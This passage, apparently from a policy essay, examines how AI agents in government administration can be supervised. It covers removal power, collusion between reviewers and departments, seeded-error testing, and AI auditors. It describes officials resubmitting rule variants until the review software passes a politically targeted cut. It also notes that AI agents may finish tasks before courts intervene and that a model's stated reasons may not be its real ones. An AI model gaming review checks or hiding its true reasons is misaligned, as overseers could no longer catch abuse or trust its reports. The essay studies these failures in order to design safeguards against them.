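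If each AI agent's authority expired after a year unless a commission with a quorum renewed it, a president would have less to gain from emptying the commission, because he would then lose the agents. The Senate could cause the same deadlock by refusing to confirm any commissioners, so the rule should cover only agents that the government could manage without for a few months.

Congress should also specify what happens if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. The Supreme Court usually strikes down only the unlawful restriction and leaves the rest of the agency's statute in force, so a commission created as independent could keep all its powers but come under the president's control. Justice Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. The original statute could provide that if the protection is struck down, the commission loses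 its power to approve agents and Congress must approve them itself.

It is unsettled how far down the ranks the president's removal power reaches. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) describes a dispute over two immigration judges that could affect federal workers much more widely. A commission would be weak if its engineers had no job protection, even if its members did. The ruling does not decide how states organise their own governments, so California or New York could still protect the members of a commission that supervises state agents.

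American and European law now differ on protecting regulators from dismissal. The EU allows companies to send personal data to the United States under a 2023 decision that relied partly on FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. European courts may be more likely to overturn that decision now that the commissioners have lost this protection, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers*.

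### Direct control of the bureaucracy

*Slaughter* increased the president's legal control over officials. Practical control has always been weaker, because one person cannot follow what nearly three million employees are doing. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expects AI to close the gap. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), given before the ruling, describes how this could work. Engineers would train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. The administration would then use the model to check whether every memo and recommendation fits the president's wishes. A president normally has time for 20 or 30 issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff would check a few of its answers with the president to keep it accurate.

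His evidence that this has begun is modest. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by Trump, used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future. That shows an administration using AI to sort text, which falls well short of using it to steer decisions.

The model's operators might also gain more control than the president. Suppose officials consult the model 100,000 times a month, it misjudges the president's view in 1 per cent of cases, and he checks 50 answers at random. About 1,000 decisions a month would then follow an opinion he does not hold, and there is a 61 per cent chance that his check would find none of them. Whoever adjusts the model could therefore change many decisions without him noticing.

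AI agents that obey every order would remove human resistance. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that such agents will not tell the press about abuses, which civil servants sometimes do, and may finish a task before a court can intervene. It lists as an unsolved problem how to give oversight bodies enough insight into the executive while keeping them independent of the president. In his lecture, Rozenshtein suggested an independent inspector general for AI, though the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 show how easily a president can remove one.

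Supporters of presidential control answer that officials who resist an elected president are resisting the voters. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that when one person is in charge, people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, cites a consumer safety agency that pursued a small Oklahoma company for four years and dropped the case after its own judge sided with the company (Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*). Rozenshtein thinks this reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion when extended to AI. If the president is the one official whom the whole nation elects, a system that applies his preferences to millions of decisions looks like perfect democratic accountability. Rozenshtein thinks that friction in the bureaucracy protects people from tyranny.

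Friction protects some people and harms others, such as those who wait a year for a permit. If voters choose a president who promised faster permits, officials who quietly delay them are thwarting the voters' choice. The democratic argument is therefore a good one for presidential control over policy, but a poor one for control over supervisors, because voters can only blame a president for what they find out. A president who can dismiss everyone with access to the agents' logs can strongly influence what voters learn before they decide whether to re-elect him.

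### Dahl's case against guardians

If an elected president should not control the supervisors, critics can ask why unelected experts should be able to stop the president's agents. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the idea, familiar from Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. He called this guardianship. Its defenders argue that people already leave surgery and flying to specialists, and that governing is at least as difficult.

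Dahl replied that governing requires moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that nobody has shown experts to be better at choosing goals. An engineer may know how likely a reactor is to fail without knowing how much risk a town should accept. Specialists also tend to know little outside their own field, and no method of selection guarantees that guardians will stay virtuous once they have power. He answered the comparison with surgery by saying that a patient can reject a surgeon's advice or find another surgeon, while people who give guardians the final say cannot easily get it back.

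None of this applies to a commission that only reports. It gives information to the people who govern and leaves the decision to them.

A commission with suspension power is a harder case. It does not govern in Dahl's sense, because it cannot set housing benefit or decide who deserves it. But a decision to suspend still involves a moral judgement. In the housing example, the case for suspension rested partly on the probability that the agent was wrong, which experts can estimate, and partly on treating a wrongly stopped payment as three times as harmful as a wrongly continued one. That ratio is the moral judgement, so parliament should set it in the statute.

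Parliament should also be able to lift a suspension by a recorded vote, and each suspension should lapse after, say, 60 days unless the commission publishes new reasons. Parliament could then take back the power it had given the experts. Dahl's objection would regain much of its force if the commission suspended every version of an agent because its members disliked the policy behind it. The objection also applies more strongly to approval than to suspension, since a commission can block a system indefinitely by never reviewing it.

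### Experts, parties, judges and lots

The choice of members affects which of these dangers is greatest. A commission without technical experts would depend on the department's explanations, because its members could not read logs or recognise a misleading test. But few people have these skills, and many of them have worked for the companies that build the agents. A commission of engineers alone may miss a fault that a caseworker would notice at once, such as a deadline that people in hospital cannot meet.

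Party-balanced membership lets the opposition see the supervisor's work from the inside. It suits disputes in which each side suspects the other of cheating, such as whether an AI system selects one party's donors for tax audits. It can also produce deadlock. No party may hold more than three of the six seats on the US Federal Election Commission, and most decisions need four votes. The commission has often split evenly over whether to pursue a case, and it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. On an AI commission, a minority of members should be able to open an investigation and publish its results, even if suspending an AI agent takes a majority. Party balance is also fragile where a president can dismiss one party's members, as the US president did at the privacy board.

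Judges are used to hearing both sides, giving reasons and ruling against governments, so they are a good choice for deciding a contested suspension. They are less suited to supervision that has to look for faults, because courts wait for someone to bring a case. A judge who approves an agent also cannot hear a later lawsuit about it, which matters in a small country with few senior judges.

Random selection is the least familiar method for this work, although courts use it for juries. No minister or party picks the members, and they are likely to include ordinary users of a service. If one adult in ten receives housing benefit, a random panel of 24 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one recipient, provided that recipients accept the invitation as often as others. Dahl proposed a similar group of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study one issue for a year with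 expert advice.

Ireland has tried this on a smaller scale. From 2016 to 2018, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people met under a Supreme Court judge to consider questions including the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners and recommended ending the ban, which voters did in a 2018 referendum. The assembly showed that people without special training can work through difficult evidence. But it met on occasional weekends and made recommendations, whereas the supervisors of an AI agent that runs every day may need to stop it at any hour.

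A mixture seems best for the housing commission. Experts in software and in benefits would do the daily work, and a former judge would chair hearings on disputed suspensions. A panel of 24 randomly chosen residents, serving for a year, would choose some of the inspections and question the commission in public about cases it had decided not to pursue. The panel would otherwise depend on the commission's staff to explain what it was looking at, so it should have a small budget to hire its own adviser.

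## Who checks the supervisors

A housing commission with expert members, a former judge and a panel of residents can still do its job badly. The panel may ask the wrong questions, and its adviser may be an old friend of the engineers whose work he explains. Parliament could appoint an inspector to watch the commission, but the inspector might also do the job badly. This is the regress of supervision, in which every supervisor seems to need another supervisor.

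### From Juvenal to Hurwicz

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. He was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, and he meant that the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. Plato had been more hopeful some five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, the character Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared the two views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He shared the prize for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Hurwicz pointed out that people consider breaking the rules, though economists often assume they don't, so even a well-designed system needs enforcement. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than obeying them, but it requires guardians,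 who can also break the rules.

The regress can be put as an argument.

1. Anyone with power over others may misuse it, and so needs a supervisor.
2. A supervisor has power over others.
3. There are only so many supervisors.

So either at least one powerful person has no supervisor, or the supervisors watch each other in a circle. Hurwicz accepted that an endless chain of dishonest guardians is logically possible, but noticed that many real rules work tolerably well. The argument's weak point is its first premise. A powerful person needs some check, but it can come from somebody with their own reason to look, such as a tenant who has lost her rent money and will care without being supervised.

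It helps to know why a supervisor failed before choosing a check. A supervisor can be lazy and approve files unread. It can be captured, meaning that it drifts towards the interests of those it supervises, like a caseworker who keeps quiet about a fault because she hopes for a job in the department. Or it can make an honest error. All three result in approval of a faulty file, but they need different treatment. The threat of dismissal, for example, won't help a careful reviewer who has misunderstood a tenancy agreement.

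### The price of an unread file

Suppose a reviewer saves 10 units of effort by signing off a file unread, and loses 200 units, in pay or reputation, if somebody catches her. If a second reviewer rechecks a share *q* of her files, she loses an average of 200*q* units for each file she signs off unread. She has no reason to skip reading once 200*q* is at least 10, so rechecking 5 per cent of her files is enough.

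The second reviewer might be lazy as well, so a third rechecks 5 per cent of the second's work, and so on. If the first layer reads 100,000 files, the second reads 5,000, the third 250 and the fourth about 12. Even an endless chain would total only 1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + … = 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05 times the first layer's work, so the extra work does not rule out the scheme.

If fear of the layer above is everyone's only motive for checking files, one unsupervised person at the top can undo the whole chain. Suppose the chain stops at the fourth layer. Nobody rechecks those 12 files, so the person responsible for them saves effort by not reading them. The third layer then has nothing to fear, and if its members realise this, they stop reading too. The second layer follows, then the first.

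The 5 per cent figure also assumes that a recheck always reveals whether the first reviewer read the file, which it usually doesn't. If 99 files in 100 are correct, an unread approval is normally right and looks exactly like a careful one. Suppose the second reviewer can prove neglect only when the file contains a fault. Even if he rechecked every file, the expected penalty would be 1 per cent of 200, or 2 units, and the first reviewer would still gain by skipping the file. One easy remedy is to make reviewers copy something from each file that they could know only by opening it, such as the income on the latest payslip. This proves that they opened the file, though not that they thought about it.

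### When silence is worth buying

Rechecking also assumes that the reviewer and the agency don't cooperate. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when they do. It describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent.

In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only the delivery and the engineer's report. If the engineer gets a fixed wage and nothing else, he has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward him, they do best if the engineer reports few faults and they share the gain. In this extreme case, the owner would do better not to hire the engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can also observe some result that depends on quality and pay him according to it.

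On this view, the housing commission appears vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the department gains 300 units by hiding a fault in its AI agent. A reviewer who keeps quiet faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 units, an expected penalty of 10. Both are better off if the department does her a favour that is worth more than 10 units to her and reduces the department's gain by less than 300.

Let *G* be the department's gain from hiding the fault, *q* the chance that somebody later discovers the concealment, *P* the reviewer's penalty and *R* her reward for reporting the fault. By keeping quiet she gives up *R* and risks *P*, so the department has to offer her at least *R* + *qP*. It cannot profitably do so if

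*R* + *qP* ≥ *G*.

If *G* is 300 and *q* is 5 per cent, a penalty alone would have to be 6,000, thirty times the original. If the penalty stays at 200, the reward would have to be 290. More rechecking cannot solve the problem by itself, because even a reviewer who was certain to be discovered would lose only 200, which is less than *G*.

The law can also punish the department for concealment. If the department loses a further *F* when somebody discovers the deal, the condition becomes *R* + *q*(*P* + *F*) ≥ *G*. An *F* of 2,000 cuts the necessary reward from 290 to 190. Heavier penalties for the original fault raise the necessary reward. If an exposed fault costs the department 500 instead of 300, the department can afford a larger bribe to hide it. So the law should punish concealment much more severely than a fault that the department admits.

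All this assumes that both sides weigh risks by their average cost, that they can keep a secret bargain, that a favour is worth as much to the reviewer as it costs the department, and that she can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If she could, a reward of 290 would tempt her to invent faults or to threaten the department that she would.

In government the third assumption is usually too pessimistic, because departments seldom hand over cash. They can offer jobs, invitations, or easy cooperation on the next inspection, but a favour that costs 300 may be worth only 100 to the recipient. The necessary reward then falls to 90. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998) treats this loss as varying with the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's dislike of risk. A legislature therefore can't fix one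 reward and expect it to work for every agent.

A department can also pay a reviewer not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. If one file in a hundred hides a fault worth 300, leaving a file unread is worth 3 to the department on average. When exactly 5 per cent of files were rechecked, the reviewer was indifferent between reading and not reading, so even a tiny favour would persuade her to stop. To prevent the deal, the rechecked share would have to rise to 6.5 per cent. The increase is small, but a scheme set just above the laziness threshold has no margin against such deals.

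Tirole's evidence that such coalitions exist comes partly from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about the workshops from foremen, who mostly sided with their employees, not because they were bribed but because they worked with them every day. Tirole thinks long relationships make coalitions easier to sustain, and he explains independent, mobile corps of civil servants partly as a defence against them. A housing commission could likewise move its reviewers between departments every two or three years. It would lose some of their knowledge of housing benefit, which matters when only a few people understand the agent.

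The formula covers bargains, but not the commissioner who would refuse a bribe yet has come to see everything the department's way. Larger penalties won't deter him, because he doesn't think he is hiding anything. Only someone with a different background is likely to notice his bias.

### Who has a reason to look

Hurwicz gave several reasons why a chain of guardians can be finite. The first is that some people won't misuse power even when they could. He called them "intervenors" if they also have the power or standing to make others behave. Sandra Palmen, the Dutch tax office lawyer whose memo parliament did not see for years, had the conscience to be an intervenor but not the power.

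Ambition can also motivate people to check supervisors. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. These officials were not elected, but exposing the scheme helped their careers and protected them from blame. A legislature can use this motive by having the commission checked by people who gain from finding problems, such as opposition members or auditors who want to build a reputation. They will sometimes exaggerate, so the commission must be able to reply in public.

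Some safeguards work without relying on anyone's motives. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. For an AI agent, the equivalents are withheld permissions and logs that nobody can alter. Somebody still has to install these safeguards, but checking an installation once is easier than watching a person every day.

Supervisors can also watch one another. In Hurwicz's smallest example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so no guard goes unwatched. For housing benefit, the commission could supervise the department's agent, the national audit office could recheck the commission's files, and the ombudsman could take complaints about the audit office. The commission could in turn supervise the software that the ombudsman uses to sort complaints.

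The circle works, as Hurwicz says, if watching someone makes them honest. But each guard's reason to watch is that others are watching it, so the guards might all stay alert or all stop checking. The three bodies might also go easy on each other, since a harsh report this year invites one in return next year. Park (2025) finds a related weakness among workers who are supposed to report each other. Because checking takes effort, they do it only when they already suspect someone. A circle needs at least one member that outsiders can prompt to resume checking.

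Tenants are the obvious outsiders to check the supervisors. A tenant who has lost €600 wants the money back even if nobody supervises her, and so does her lawyer. If she wins in court after the commission has approved the decision, the court has found a fault in the commission's work as well as the department's. Nobody supervises the final court either, but parliament can change the law if it dislikes the result.

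The commission could let outsiders check its work by publishing how many files it read, which faults it found, how quickly it acted and which warnings it set aside. Journalists, rival experts and the opposition have reasons to read this, and readers with no ties to the department are the most likely to notice capture. But the commission writes these reports itself, and a captured commission could distort them. A second body should therefore hold a copy of the underlying records, with personal details protected, so that someone can compare them with the published reports.

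Hurwicz puts voters above all other guardians because they can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and they have a reason to when their own safety or money is at stake. This holds for a scandal everyone can see, but it is less convincing for a commission that misses 200 faulty benefit decisions a year, since voters choose a government every few years on dozens of issues. Even after the Dutch childcare scandal, the prime minister's party won the next election.

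### Ann, Bob and the missing money

Every check described so far depends on someone finding a real fault that the supervisor has missed. The economist David Rahman proposes creating the fault instead. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the money in the till. She pays Bob to compare it with the day's bills and report any mismatch.

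If Ann paid Bob a bonus for finding mismatches, he would report one every night without counting, and if she paid it for finding none, he would never report one. A fixed wage would give him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

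The payments must be set so that the monitor does better by checking than by guessing. In Rahman's main example, a monitor checks whether a worker has worked, and checking takes one unit of effort. The owner secretly asks the worker to work with probability *μ* and to be idle the rest of the time. The monitor gets 1/*μ* for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − *μ*) for correctly reporting idleness. If the worker is idle 5 per cent of the time, these payments are about 1.05 and 20. A monitor who checks earns 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 on average, which leaves 1 after subtracting the effort. A monitor who always guesses "work", or always guesses "idle", also earns 1 on average, without effort. The three choices are therefore equal, and slightly larger payments make checking the best one.

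The monitor's reward must be larger when tests are rarer. If the owner asks the worker to idle in one period out of a thousand, the monitor must get about 1,000 units for spotting it. Rahman admits that real employers face limits on what they can pay. The scheme also fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner asked him to do, which is the collusion problem Tirole described.

Rahman's monitor should not own the firm either, because an owner who had to pay the worker after confirming his effort would prefer not to confirm it. A housing department that pays for redress from its own budget has a similar reason not to want its board to find faults.

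Under Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage if he truthfully reports a waiter's theft on a night when Ann has taken nothing. This does not happen in Rahman's theory, because the worker does as he is told when the incentives are right. But an AI agent makes mistakes that nobody has planned, so anyone adapting the deal should base a reviewer's pay only on files whose correct answer the tester already knows.

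### Seeded errors

In AI supervision, the equivalent of the money Ann takes is a seeded error, a known fault that a tester places among real cases to see whether the supervisor finds it. The national audit office might alter copies of 100 housing files, so that an income is wrong or a tenant appears to have moved, and mix them with the files the commission reviews. If the commission finds 60, its estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, though with only 100 seeded errors, chance could easily move the result ten percentage points either way.

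The estimate can also be used to calculate how many real errors the commission missed. If it found 300 real errors over the same period, and found real and planted errors at the same rate, the files it read contained about 500 real errors and it missed about 200. This holds only if the planted errors are like the real ones.

The seeded errors may not be representative of real ones. Suppose half of the 100 seeded errors are wrong sums and half are misread tenancy agreements. The commission finds 45 of the wrong sums and 15 of the misreadings, again 60 in total. If nine out of ten real errors are misreadings, it finds only 36 per cent of real errors (0.1 × 90 per cent + 0.9 × 30 per cent). The audit office should therefore report the detection rate for each type. It can copy errors that courts and complainants have exposed, but these will resemble the errors people already notice, and it cannot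 plant types of error that nobody has thought of.

Giving the same files to two reviewers is a way to check them without inventing faults. Economists have studied this way of checking workers; Bohren and Kravitz describe a firm that hires extra people to repeat some of its assigned tasks. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her detection rate is about 50 per cent and the files contain about 100 errors. Together they found 80, so about 20 were missed. This estimate is reliable only if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same errors. If both find the easy errors and overlook the hard ones, their lists match closely and the estimate is too low. The same problem arises when AI auditors fail together.

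Seeded errors separate laziness from honest error better than ordinary rechecking, though not perfectly. A reviewer who reads nothing finds almost none of them, while a careful one finds perhaps 60 per cent. A penalty of 200 for each miss would therefore punish the careful reviewer too. Because reading carefully avoids the penalty only 60 per cent of the time, the share of files with seeded errors would have to rise from 5 per cent to 8.3 per cent to discourage laziness, and she would lose an average of almost 7 units per file for mistakes she tried to avoid. It is fairer to leave single misses unpunished and investigate reviewers whose detection rate is far below their colleagues'. The tester should also count false alarms, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging every file.

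Seeded errors can discourage collusion. Suppose auditors have planted half of the faults a reviewer comes across, and neither she nor the department can tell which. Hiding a fault is then equally likely to gain the department 300 or to make the reviewer pay her penalty. A penalty just above 300 is enough to stop the deal, compared with 6,000 under ordinary rechecking. But the department may recognise its own real faults. If so, the reviewer can infer from its offer of a favour that the fault is real and safe to hide.

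Governments already use such tests elsewhere. Rahman gives the example of American airports, where managers add images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens or send people through with hidden weapons. He also cites Congress's audit office, the GAO, which has sent undercover investigators to carry nuclear materials across the border and to obtain billing numbers from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, without proper documents. These examples show that such tests are practical, but not how much they improve performance. The results can be embarrassing. In 2015 leaked findings showed that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the acting head of the agency lost his post.

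The same approach can test whether a commission acts on what it finds. Auditors could introduce a faulty rule about landlords into a copy of the housing agent that has no access to real payments, then time how long the commission takes to suspend the rule. Only the audit office should hold the list of tests, and it must remove every altered file before anyone uses one to pay or refuse a tenant.

### Patrols and alarms

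Auditors who plant errors look for trouble themselves, while legislators more often wait for someone to report it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these two methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In the first, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, by reading documents, holding hearings and commissioning studies. In the second, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what agencies are doing, complain and go to court, and it steps in when they raise a problem.

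Scholars at the time often accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it sensibly preferred alarms. A patrol spends most of its time on things nobody minds, whereas an alarm directs members to problems voters care about, and others do much of the work of finding them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds the political scientist Morris Fiorina's less flattering explanation that patient monitoring wins members few votes. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars thought.

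*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) found that improper payments by federal agencies to contractors and clients fell after congressional hearings, but only by a small amount compared with the size of the problem. Its focus on improper payments makes the study unusually relevant to benefit systems. A parliament should not expect hearings alone to do much to keep a housing agent and its commission honest.

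Oversight that relies on complaints works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. A claimant who met her caseworker may have seen what the caseworker overlooked, but a claimant whose case was decided automatically often sees only the result. She may not know that software made the decision, which data it used or how it treated people like her, and she may assume that a computer got the sum right. People who never received an offer or an inspection have no letter to query, and people whom the agent has overpaid have little reason to complain until the department asks for the money back.

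In the housing example, 1,330 tenants lost €600 each and knew it within weeks. Suppose that a different fault, a rounding rule for irregular wages, underpays 9,000 tenants by €12 a month each, or €108,000 a month in total. If 2 per cent notice and a third of those complain, the department gets 60 complaints, scattered among thousands about other things. A patrol would find this fault quickly if the reviewer recognised the error, since a random sample of 100 files would have a 95 per cent chance of including an affected tenant.

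A parliament can also make it easier for people to notice and report mistakes. Letters to tenants could state that software made the decision, which income and address it used, and how similar households were treated. The commission could ask a few hundred tenants each month whether those facts were right, which would reach people who never complain. Complaints about the commission itself should go to someone else, because a negligent commission could ignore evidence of its own negligence.

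### Matching the check to the failure

| Check | Laziness | Capture | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking by another reviewer | Good, if the file shows whether anyone read it | Weak when the department has much to hide | Good only if the two reviewers miss different things |
| Bodies that check one another | Fair, unless all of them relax | Fair, unless they protect each other | Fair |
| Complaints and courts | Fair | Good, because complainants want exposure | Good for losses people notice, poor for hidden ones |
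| Publication | Weak | Good, if outsiders can compare it with the records | Fair, if experts read it |
| Seeded errors | Good | Weak if the department can recognise its own faults | Good at measuring known types |

Capture is the hardest of the three to detect, because a captured supervisor can read every file and pass every test while going easy on the department's real problems. Protection from dismissal guards supervisors against a minister's threats, but they may still be lenient with a minister who is their friend. The best defence is outsiders who stand to gain from exposure, followed by rotating staff.

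The other two failures take fairly little work to tackle. Suppose the housing commission reviews 12,000 files a year at ten minutes each, or 2,000 hours of work. Rechecking 5 per cent of them takes 100 hours. Preparing 100 seeded errors at two hours each takes another 200, so parliament would spend the equivalent of about 15 per cent of the commission's reviewing time on checking the quality of its reviews. That seems reasonable, given that the commission can stop a faulty agent from deciding 300,000 people's payments. If money is short, seeded errors should come first, because without a detection rate nobody can interpret a report that the commission found nothing wrong.

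### When a new government inherits the checks

These remedies assume that the people who run the system want it to obey the law, or at least fear getting caught if it doesn't. Andrew Peterson, a political scientist at the University of Poitiers, argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) that a later government with other aims can learn how to abuse AI from the same rules, tests and records that make it usable in public administration.

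Governments cannot rely on a language model's output alone, so they add thresholds, standard reasons and reviews that either pass an action or flag it. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface", meaning alignment with law and procedure rather than the wider sense used in AI safety. Many actions are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. If the boundary is stable, officials can submit successive versions of a doubtful policy and use the ones that pass.

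Suppose a new housing minister wants to cut payments in cities that voted against her. The reviewing software would flag an openly political rule at once, so her officials try various residence checks, each defensible on paper, until it accepts one that hits those cities hardest. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of both passing and surviving long enough to matter, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and about 87 per cent after 200. With human officers, 200 attempts would require a great many conversations, and somebody would probably refuse or talk to a journalist.

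Peterson's model has three stages. Earlier legislatures set the safeguards, then a government under pressure to save money adopts AI and standardises its reviews, and finally a successor inherits the result. The successor may be democratic or autocratic. If it is autocratic, the probability that it escapes democratic constraints is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−*μ*), with *μ* = *μ*₀ + *ηxs*.

Here *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* is the share of decisions that pass through the AI system, and *s* is how standardised the reviews are. *μ* measures how vulnerable the system is to abuse within the rules, *μ*₀ is the part of that vulnerability that exists without the AI system, and *η* is smaller when safeguards are stronger. Standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, which lowers *F*₀, but it also makes the reviews easier to learn, which raises *μ*.

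The following figures are invented. They set *x* at 0.8, *μ*₀ at 0.1 and *η* at 1.

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 23% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 39% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 56% | 67% |

The first round of standardisation helps because it exposes crude abuses. The second adds little deterrence and makes the rules easier to exploit, so the total risk rises again. Peterson also expects the danger to last, because a budget crisis may push a government to automate widely, and later governments find it too expensive to undo all of it.

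This is a formal model without data, and much of its result depends on its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that standardisation leaves the grey area between lawful and unlawful actions roughly as large as before. Clearer rules may shrink it, and Peterson acknowledges in an appendix that the reversal can disappear if they shrink it fast enough. He also offers testable predictions. After a change of government, procedurally correct but publicly disputed actions should be more common where AI reviews more decisions and officials can repeatedly try out proposals on it. The effect should be weaker where the AI only advises.

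Peterson's most useful distinction is between records that help overseers and feedback that helps insiders. A commission can keep full logs without letting a minister's staff query its reviewing software as often as they like. He suggests limiting the number of attempts, separating the people who evaluate a policy from those who carry it out, and making it quick to challenge and reverse a harmful decision. For the housing agent, the law could allow five submissions of a proposed rule and require that the rejected drafts go to the commission along with the final one. If four rejected drafts had tried to cut payments in the same cities, the commission could then check whether the fifth did the same thing in another way.

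The same reasoning limits how much the audit office should reveal about seeded errors. If it uses the same 100 each year, the commission will learn to find those, and the department will learn what the commission looks for. But tenants are entitled to know the rules that decide their benefit, so secrecy should cover only the test cases, and only until the audit office has used them. It can then publish them with the results and write new ones.

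## Using AI to supervise AI

After the landlords merged, a caseworker at the housing commission was able to read 20 files in a little over three hours because each held a few ordinary documents and the agent had made a simple mistake. A later agent might draw on 400 facts about each household and take dozens of actions in a single case. Even the commission's whole staff could not read all its logs, and someone who did read them might not understand why it acted as it did. The commission would probably have another AI system read the logs, and its members would then judge the agent largely based on the second system's reports.

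### Speed, coverage and cost

An AI auditor could have read all 1,400 files on the day the agent stopped the payments, and the commission could have suspended the rule two days earlier. An auditor that can read every file also has a chance of finding faults too rare to turn up in a sample.

Using AI to review decisions could save a lot of money. People would need 167,000 hours to review a million decisions, which would cost €5 million at €30 an hour. If an AI system could read each file for 5 cents, it could read them all for €50,000, but the 5 cents is a guess and thorough reading may cost far more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released that September, mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use in which the model operates other software.

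A quick check of every file may also be too shallow to find much. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs on three companies. The experimenters had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. When the reviewer could look up only one figure, it caught about a third of the planted errors, twice as many as it would have caught by choosing a figure at random. A commission that claims its software read every file should therefore publish how many of the underlying documents the software opened.

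People and machines tend to notice different things, which is a good reason to use both. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared human inspectors with two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, at finding flaws that make software hard to use. Together, the chatbots found fewer than half of the problems the inspectors found, but they found 55 that no inspector had noticed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without help. Both experiments used older models, so people probably contribute a smaller share of the work now.

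### Lessons from administrative law

Governments have long relied on experts whom they cannot fully check. The US Congress sets up agencies to supply expertise it lacks, but an agency may drift from the purpose Congress gave it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to the law that governs these agencies for rules on letting AI systems help govern AI.

Under that law, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Congress must be explicit if it wants the agency to decide questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people should design some things themselves, such as the thresholds for critical risks and the rules for autonomous AI in the military, or closely direct the AI that designs them. If the housing commission told its AI auditor to "find unfair decisions", the auditor would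 have to decide what is unfair. The commission could instead give it a principle that a caseworker can also apply, such as "find every payment the agent stopped although the tenant still lives there and pays rent".

Courts also use procedure to make up for expertise they lack. Under "hard look" review, a judge checks whether an agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons, without deciding whether its choice was the best one. In 1983 the US Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags, and the judges could see that without knowing how to build a car.

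An agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it actually had, and may not invent better ones later. This is hard to enforce against an AI system, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's reasoning could eventually give courts a better guarantee than they get from human officials. Progress is not assured. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, although it considers the new model better aligned overall.

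The commission can partly test the AI auditor's stated reason by changing the relevant fact and running the case again. Suppose the auditor approves a decision to stop a payment "because the tenant paid no rent in March". Staff add a March rent payment to a copy of the file and rerun the auditor. If it still approves the decision and gives no other ground, the stated reason probably did not affect its approval. Staff cannot repeat a human official's decision this way, because she would remember the first one.

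Caputo also recommends public participation, because the people affected know things that experts don't. Tenants could comment on the auditor's instructions before the commission adopts them. In one of his examples from AI companies, an AI system researches and proposes a risk threshold, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. A commission could use the same arrangement to decide how many stopped payments in a day should trigger an alert.

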